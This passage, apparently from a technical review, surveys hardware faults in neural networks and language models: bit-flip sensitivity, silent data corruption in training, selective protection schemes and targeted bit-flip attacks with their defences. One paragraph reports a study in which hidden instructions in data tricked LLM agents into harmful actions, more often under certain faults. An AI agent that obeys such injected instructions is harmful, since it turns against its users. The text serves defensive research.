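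Crashes and silent output changes also depend differently on bit position. Flips in most positions crashed roughly 10% to 33% of runs but silently changed the output in about 1% or fewer. Flips in the top exponent bit of a 32-bit register silently changed the output in 23% of runs for GPT-2 and 24% for Llama 3.2, which agrees with LLMFI. Flipping the lowest bit, which is nearly harmless in a weight, crashed 26% of runs, perhaps because it produces an address that the processor cannot use for numbers several bytes long.

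The studies disagree about early layers. In Llama 3.2 3B, errors in the first layer changed the output almost 30% of the time, far more than errors in the middle and later layers. The first three layers of GPT-2 Large were also among its most vulnerable, whereas LLMFI found that early blocks were the least sensitive to errors. The studies also used different models and failure tests, so the injection method may not explain the disagreement. Both studies found weaknesses near the output. Chai and colleagues found that the most sensitive part was the final layer, which turns activations into scores for each possible token.

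### Training on machines that miscalculate

Faults during training can end up in the finished model. In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) used 15 real machines that had failed a cloud company's tests because they produced silent errors. They paired each one with a healthy machine running the same training. Healthy machines gave bit-for-bit identical results, so any difference within a pair came from a fault.

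The team first checked the output of every attention and feed-forward part against the correct values, replacing any wrong ones so that errors could not build up. Three machines made no errors. On the worst machine, 2.9% of the values in the forward attention calculation were wrong, but on all except two machines the share was below 2 in 100,000. On one machine, the corrupted values in a single calculation were off by an average of trillions of times the correct value.

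These errors had little effect on the gradients, which determine how training changes the weights. In the worst case, the difference between the faulty and correct gradients was 5.1% of the size of the correct ones.

Ma and colleagues then let the errors accumulate while they trained a model with about 8 billion weights for 2,500 steps. The loss stayed almost identical to that on the healthy machine, but the weights drifted steadily away from the healthy machine's weights. The speed of this drift was similar on most machines, even though their error rates were very different. The team concludes that a small error puts training on a different path, and the weights then diverge mainly because of the shape of the loss surface.

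Hardware faults can change the course of training without making the final model worse. When the team fine-tuned Mistral-7B on sets of questions, most of the faulty machines produced models about as accurate as the healthy machine's. Their answers differed from the healthy machine's model no more than if the team had shuffled the training data differently.

One model, however, scored zero on a reading test on which the healthy machine's model scored 90.8%. The failed model's loss had spiked near the end of training, leaving no time to recover. In the earlier test, the machine that trained it had made errors in only about 2 in a billion forward attention values, while the machine with errors in 2.9% of those values produced a model that scored 90.6%. The comparison is imperfect because the checks in the earlier test slowed the machines down, which can make faults rarer. *Connecting the Impact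 of Silent Data Corruption With Different Training Characteristics* also studied faulty hardware and found that the damage depends strongly on how stable the training is.

### Simulated defects over thousands of training runs

Because real faulty machines are scarce, *LLM-PRISM* (Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues, 2026) simulated permanent defects in the detailed design of NVIDIA's H100 processor. It recorded how each defect corrupted results and replayed those patterns in 7,664 training runs of two small GPT-2 models. Depending on the model and number format, 57% to 76% of runs ended with a perplexity within 1% of normal.

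Faults active in up to 1% of training steps had no measurable effect on perplexity, while those active in 5% or more did harm. In FP16, even a fault active at every step usually had little effect, with a median perplexity of 28.58 compared with 28.54 without faults. But the worst 5% of those runs ended with a perplexity above 192. Errors in the weight gradients were comparatively harmless, partly because training averages these gradients across all the processors.

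Tyagi and colleagues rank FP8, an 8-bit floating-point format, as the most resilient, followed by BF16 and then FP16. LLMFI ranks the two 16-bit formats in the opposite order. Tyagi and colleagues base their ranking on how widely perplexity varied, so it leaves out runs that crashed. The table gives the outcomes for the smaller model.

| Format | Crashed | Finished with a changed perplexity | Total affected |
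|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 | 16.7% | 11.0% | 27.7% |
| BF16 | 26.9% | 6.3% | 33.2% |
| FP8 | 41.9% | 0.5% | 42.4% |

FP16 ranks first by crash count, ahead of BF16, as in LLMFI. But someone training a model may prefer a crash to unnoticed damage to the model, and FP8 does best by that standard.

### Real faults are often not single random flips

*Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports 18 confirmed incidents of silent data corruption, on 13 processors, in 35 million GPU-hours of monitored training at ByteDance. That is one incident per 1.9 million GPU-hours, or about one every eight days for a job on 10,000 processors. Only three of the 18 caused a visible failure, such as a NaN in the loss.

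Every incident came from a processor that made errors repeatedly, whereas most injection studies assume a one-off flip on healthy hardware. The monitor checked only a sample of some operations, so it may have missed rare one-off errors. In one faulty matrix unit, wrong values appeared at regular intervals, usually four in a row. Of the eight faulty machines the team studied closely, one had single-bit flips in its memory, and ECC did not report the flip they traced.

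In *SDCs in the Wild*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 23 defective processors from ByteDance's clusters. Whether an error appeared depended on the type of calculation, the number format and the input values. Some processors produced huge errors, while one tested on matrix multiplication was off by less than a thousandth. When the team reran the workload that had exposed each fault, the error came back every time on some processors and as rarely as once in 100 million attempts on others.

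ECC error counts, temperatures and clock speeds showed no sign of the defects, and standard stress tests missed more than 60% of the defective devices. Xie and colleagues had excluded permanent faults from their experiments partly because they considered such faults relatively easy to detect.

### Random flips compared with chosen ones

In Huang, Di and Li's study, a random weight flip present from the start of the prompt lowered average accuracy across all 13 tasks from 59.2% to 57.7%, a loss of about one correct answer in 40. By contrast, one well-chosen flip reduced the accuracy of each of the seven BF16 models in *SBFA* to zero.

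The average does not show how many weight bits are critical, because LLMFI drew a new random flip for every trial. The loss could come from a few flips that ruin every answer or from many that each spoil a few answers. If the whole loss came from flips that disable the model completely, about one weight bit in 40 would be critical in that sense.

In *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?*, Rubey, Coalson and colleagues (2026) flipped two bits in a random weight of language models acting as agents, which choose actions and use software tools. Qwen3.6-27B's accuracy on a set of smart-home commands fell from 75.6% to 71.4%. Its answers also became 51% longer on average, mainly because a few damaged copies repeated one token until they reached the length limit. Agents can sometimes correct themselves. On another benchmark, for example, this model still completed the task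 in about a quarter of the faulty runs that contained an invalid tool call.

Some random faults affect safety without reducing accuracy. Rubey and colleagues also tested whether instructions hidden in the data that an agent reads could trick it into harmful actions. Across all the random faults, these attacks succeeded against Qwen3.6-27B 32.5% of the time, compared with 32.7% without faults. The team then took one fault that had made the agent fall for an attack and tested it on the whole benchmark. With this fault, attacks succeeded 43% of the time, up from 31%, and the agent completed 58% of its ordinary tasks, up from 56%. In tasks set in the workplace chat program Slack, the attack success rate rose from 57% to 92%.

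## Protecting only the bits that matter

If only a few bits matter, protecting them should prevent most failures with little overhead. The 2017 accelerator study predicted 100 times fewer failures for about 20% more latch area, but that figure came from a mathematical model. Later teams tested selective protection by injecting faults and got more mixed results.

### Clipping activations instead of finding bits

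Ranger, a tool from three of BinFI's authors, reduces the out-of-range values that high-order flips produce, without locating critical bits. Chen, Li and Pattabiraman (2020) describe it in *A Low-cost Fault Corrector for Deep Neural Networks through Range Restriction*. Ranger first needs the largest output that each activation function, such as ReLU, produces on about a fifth of the training data. It then adds a step after each function that lowers any larger value to that maximum.

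Ranger also applies each ReLU's limit to any pooling step that follows it. Suppose one ReLU normally outputs at most 10 and the next at most 1,000, and a fault in the max pooling between them turns a 2 into 1,026. If only the ReLUs have limits, the error passes through the next convolution, and the second ReLU reduces it only to 1,000. A limit of 10 on the pooling step reduces the faulty value to 10 before it reaches the convolution.

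Chen and colleagues flipped random bits in the 32-bit fixed-point activations of eight networks. In the six image classifiers, the share of flips that changed the label fell from an average of 14.92% to 0.44%. For the two steering models, they averaged the failure rate over error limits from 15 to 120 degrees. It fell from 24.98% to 0.49% for Comma.ai's model, but only from 20.42% to 7.35% for NVIDIA's Dave. The team blames Dave's last step, an arctangent that can turn a small error into a large change of angle. The paper's headline average for steering, a fall from 23.76% to 2.49%, matches a version of Dave that they retrained to avoid this step.

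None of the networks lost accuracy. Ranger added 0.53% to the arithmetic on average and about 2.4% to the measured running time.

These experiments left out faults in the last layer, where clipping doesn't help because the values there directly decide the answer. The layer holds only 0.0047% of VGG16's values, so Chen and colleagues suggest computing it twice. The number format also works in Ranger's favour, since fixed point with many integer bits has a lot of spare range to clip. INT8 already has a narrow range, so there is little to clip.

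### Triplicating the most sensitive weight bits

Small quantised networks therefore need another kind of protection. In *FKeras*, Weng, Meza and colleagues (2024) studied a network that compresses sensor data at the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator. Each chip holds 2,120 six-bit weights and reloads them every four hours. Radiation flips a bit about every 15 seconds, or about 960 times between reloads. The existing design stores three copies of every weight and takes a majority vote, which triples the storage needed.

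To find out which bits deserve copies, FKeras scores each weight by the curvature of the loss, its second derivative. Let θ be the list of all the weights. The tool finds the few directions vᵢ in which the loss curves most, along with the curvature λᵢ in each, and calculates

score = Σ λᵢ (vᵢ · θ) vᵢ.

This gives each weight one score. For a network with two weights, θ = (0.5, −0.5), and one direction, v = (0.8, 0.6) with λ = 10, the product v · θ is 0.1 and the scores are 0.8 and 0.6, so the first weight ranks higher. FKeras then lists the top bit of every weight in order of score, then every second bit, and so on.

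Most of the ranking's accuracy comes from bit position. The ranking had a rank correlation of 0.61 with the measured damage, compared with 0.57 for ordering the bits from highest to lowest position.

Weng and colleagues also flipped each of the 12,720 weight bits in turn. They called a bit sensitive if flipping it raised the network's average error at all, and 63.5% of the bits were sensitive by this definition. But the top bits, one sixth of the total, accounted for 71% of the added error.

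The team then flipped 960 random bits at once in repeated trials. The flips did no harm in 13.4% of trials with no protection and in all of them with the sensitive 63.5% of bits protected, so the bits that were harmless alone were also harmless together. The team assumed that protected bits never flip and took the list of sensitive bits from the exhaustive test, so the simulation did not test the curvature ranking.

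Weng and colleagues report no measured saving in chip area. In terms of stored bits alone, keeping two extra copies of 63.5% of the bits adds 127% to storage, compared with 200% for two extra copies of every bit.

The saving depends heavily on the network. In a smaller version, all 10,240 bits were sensitive, so selective protection would save nothing. In a larger and more accurate version, only 6.5% of the 61,344 bits were sensitive, or about 4,000 bits, which is fewer than in either of the other two networks.

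### A few critical bits can affect most weights

Even when critical bits are rare, protecting them can add a lot of overhead if they are spread across many weights. In *A machine-learning-guided framework for fault-tolerant DNNs*, Traiola, Kritikakou and Sentieys counted a bit as critical if flipping it lowered accuracy by more than 0.5%, and added error-correcting code only to weights that contained such a bit. They also stored one extra bit per weight to mark whether it was protected.

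| Network and format | Critical bits | Extra memory, all weights protected | Extra memory, critical weights only | Memory saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5, FP32 | 1.77% | 18.75% | 13.05% | 30% |
| LeNet-5, 8-bit fixed point | 0.30% | 50% | 13.08% | 74% |
| ResNet-18, FP32 | 8.44% | 18.75% | 16.61% | 11% |
| ResNet-18, 8-bit fixed point | 4.22% | 50% | 14.98% | 70% |

In the FP32 version of LeNet-5, fewer than 2% of the bits are critical, but the memory figures imply that about 53% of the weights need protection, close to the share that Hong and colleagues found in most classifiers. A code that protects whole weights therefore saves little memory. Storing two extra copies of each weight's top exponent bit would add 6.25% to the memory the weights take up, but it would miss critical bits in other positions.

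Critical bits are also hard to predict because they are rare. Traiola and colleagues tested a sample of bits and trained a classifier to predict which of the rest were critical. For the 8-bit LeNet-5, the classifier missed about two thirds of the critical bits. A version adjusted for their rarity missed almost none, but it wrongly marked 6.1% of all bits as critical, about 20 times the number that actually were.

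### Language models: what the teams measured

Xie and colleagues save work by ignoring errors that a language model can tolerate. Their system, ReaLM, builds on a standard check for matrix multiplication. The check calculates the sum of each column of the result a second way, using the sums of the inputs, and a mismatch reveals an error. The usual method repeats the multiplication after any mismatch. ReaLM discards mismatches below a threshold, counts the rest, and repeats the multiplication only if there are too many.

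The team tested this by simulating a chip running at reduced voltage, which saves energy but causes more errors. In one attention component of OPT-1.3B, the errors raised perplexity by 18.54 without protection and by 0.29 with ReaLM. The checking circuits added 1.42% to the chip's area and 1.79% to its power use, but total energy was 23% lower than with earlier methods.

That result covers one component at a time, and the saving depends on which one. The saving reached 36% in the most tolerant component of OPT-1.3B, but only about 3% in the two that feed into normalisation. Most large errors in those two components are harmful, so ReaLM can ignore few of them.

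*Not All Errors Are Equal* proposes four software remedies based on its fault-injection results. The most selective adds the same kind of column check only to matrices that don't expand the activations. It recovered 80% to 90% of the accuracy lost to faults while checking about 31% of the matrix arithmetic. The team estimated the overhead by counting operations, not by measuring running time.

Another remedy generates the first output token twice, because faults at that point do the most harm on fixed-answer tasks. The model reads the prompt once and saves its activations, then processes the last prompt token again and compares the two results. If they differ, it starts over. This caught 82.2% of the harmful faults and made the first token take 3.37% longer. Most of the faults it missed had corrupted the saved activations, so both attempts gave the same wrong token. A corrupted weight could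 go undetected in the same way. Generating the token a third time and taking a vote would correct errors without a restart, but this has only been proposed.

The third remedy runs the down-projections in INT8. On the ARC science questions, this raised Phi's accuracy under faults from 81.76% to 83.01% but lowered its normal accuracy from 85.20% to 84.39%. By these figures, the change improves overall accuracy only if faults occur during more than about 39% of questions, far more often than particle strikes would cause them.

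The last remedy is to put more worked examples in the prompt. Going from zero to ten examples raised accuracy under faults from 78.46% to 81.76%. A method for choosing the number automatically remains future work.

### How much protection each method buys

The results so far allow a rough comparison between the share of bits protected and the failures removed. For weight bits, the shares and overheads count only storage.

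| Method | What it protects | Failures removed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranger, six classifiers | activations outside the last layer | 97% | 0.5% more arithmetic |
| Ranger, original Dave | activations outside the last layer | 64% | 0.4% more arithmetic |
| Triplication, collider network | top bit of each weight (17% of bits) | 71% of the added error from single flips | 33% more storage |
| Triplication, collider network | all sensitive bits (64% of bits) | 100% | 127% more storage |
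| Column checks, language models | 31% of matrix arithmetic | 80–90% of the lost accuracy | about 31% of the cost of full checking |
| First token generated twice | the first output token | 82% | 3.4% longer wait for that token |

Protecting a minority of a network prevents most of the damage in several of these tests, but preventing the last failures can require protecting much more of it. In the collider network, raising the share of failures prevented from 71% to 100% means protecting almost four times as many bits. Ranger has the lowest overhead of these methods.

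*LM-Fix* (2025), a system that checks language models for faults, detects up to 99% of single bit flips and adds only about 1% to 7.7% to the running time.

### Random faults and attackers

The main objection to selective protection is that an attacker can move on to an unprotected bit. Suppose a model has 10,000 critical bits and a designer protects 9,900 of them. Random flips will cause about 99% fewer failures, but an attacker can still ruin the model by flipping any one of the remaining 100. SBFA excluded the part of a Llama model where many of its known critical bits lay and still found 18 others.

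A ranking that works for random faults may miss the bits that attackers choose. *SANAI* (Rahaman, Lobo and colleagues, 2026) protects only the high bits of weights in selected layers and stores the check bits in the lowest bits of other layers, so the model needs no extra memory. For random errors in language models, the team chose layers by the size of their weights. Under attack, this method left out the small attention matrices that the attacks target, and the model collapsed as if unprotected. Ranking by each weight multiplied by its gradient included those matrices even when the team protected only 10% of the model.

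Their tests on image classifiers show how an attack can get around partial protection. They used progressive bit search to choose 500 flips and protected 10% of each network. In ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, the code repaired every error in the protected weights, but flips in the other 90% still left accuracy at 1.5%. In four other tests, on ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 with smaller images, accuracy returned to near normal.

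SANAI's tests with random errors rest on the assumption that errors strike only the protected layers, so they don't show that the other layers can do without protection.

The usual reply to the objection is that protection helps if it forces an attacker to make more flips. Each extra flip has to hit a particular bit, and Rowhammer can flip only weak cells. In the small language model Qwen2-0.5B, 26 flips did severe damage without protection. An attacker who knew how Rahaman and colleagues had grouped the weights needed about 600 flips, 23 times as many, to do the same damage. When a secret key scattered the weights among the groups, 1,300 errors did no lasting harm. An attacker who also had the key could still do damage.

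*Rotated Robustness* offers stronger evidence, from a defence that makes individual bits less critical instead of guarding them. It mixes the activations entering a layer and applies the reverse mixing to the weights, so the layer's output stays almost the same. An outlier activation of 6 spread evenly over 1,024 positions adds only about 0.19 to each, so a flipped weight no longer multiplies one huge number. Without this defence, progressive bit search pushed perplexity above 100 in eight language models after 2 to 18 flips. With it, two models crossed that threshold at 79 and 99 flips, and the other six stayed below it through all 100 flips. An attacker who knew the mixing would have to change thousands of bits to recreate a specific one-bit failure.

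The defence slowed prompt processing by 5% to 14% and token generation by up to 10%. It covers only the INT8 weights of the main matrices, so an attacker could instead target the scales, which are more fragile.

How much these extra flips deter an attacker also depends on the memory. GPUHammer produced eight flips, too few for an attack that needs 79. GPUThor produces far more than 79 with ECC off, so the difficulty there is hitting the right bits.

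A defence designed to stop attackers can fail against random faults. RADAR, an earlier method, checks weights in groups and disables any group that looks corrupted, which works best when an attacker flips only a few bits. *Rotated Robustness* tested it on four models with random flips at a rate of three per 10,000 bits, using groups of 512 INT8 weights. At that rate, about 70% of groups contain at least one flip. All four models failed in every one of 1,000 trials with RADAR, compared with at most 3.4% of trials without protection.
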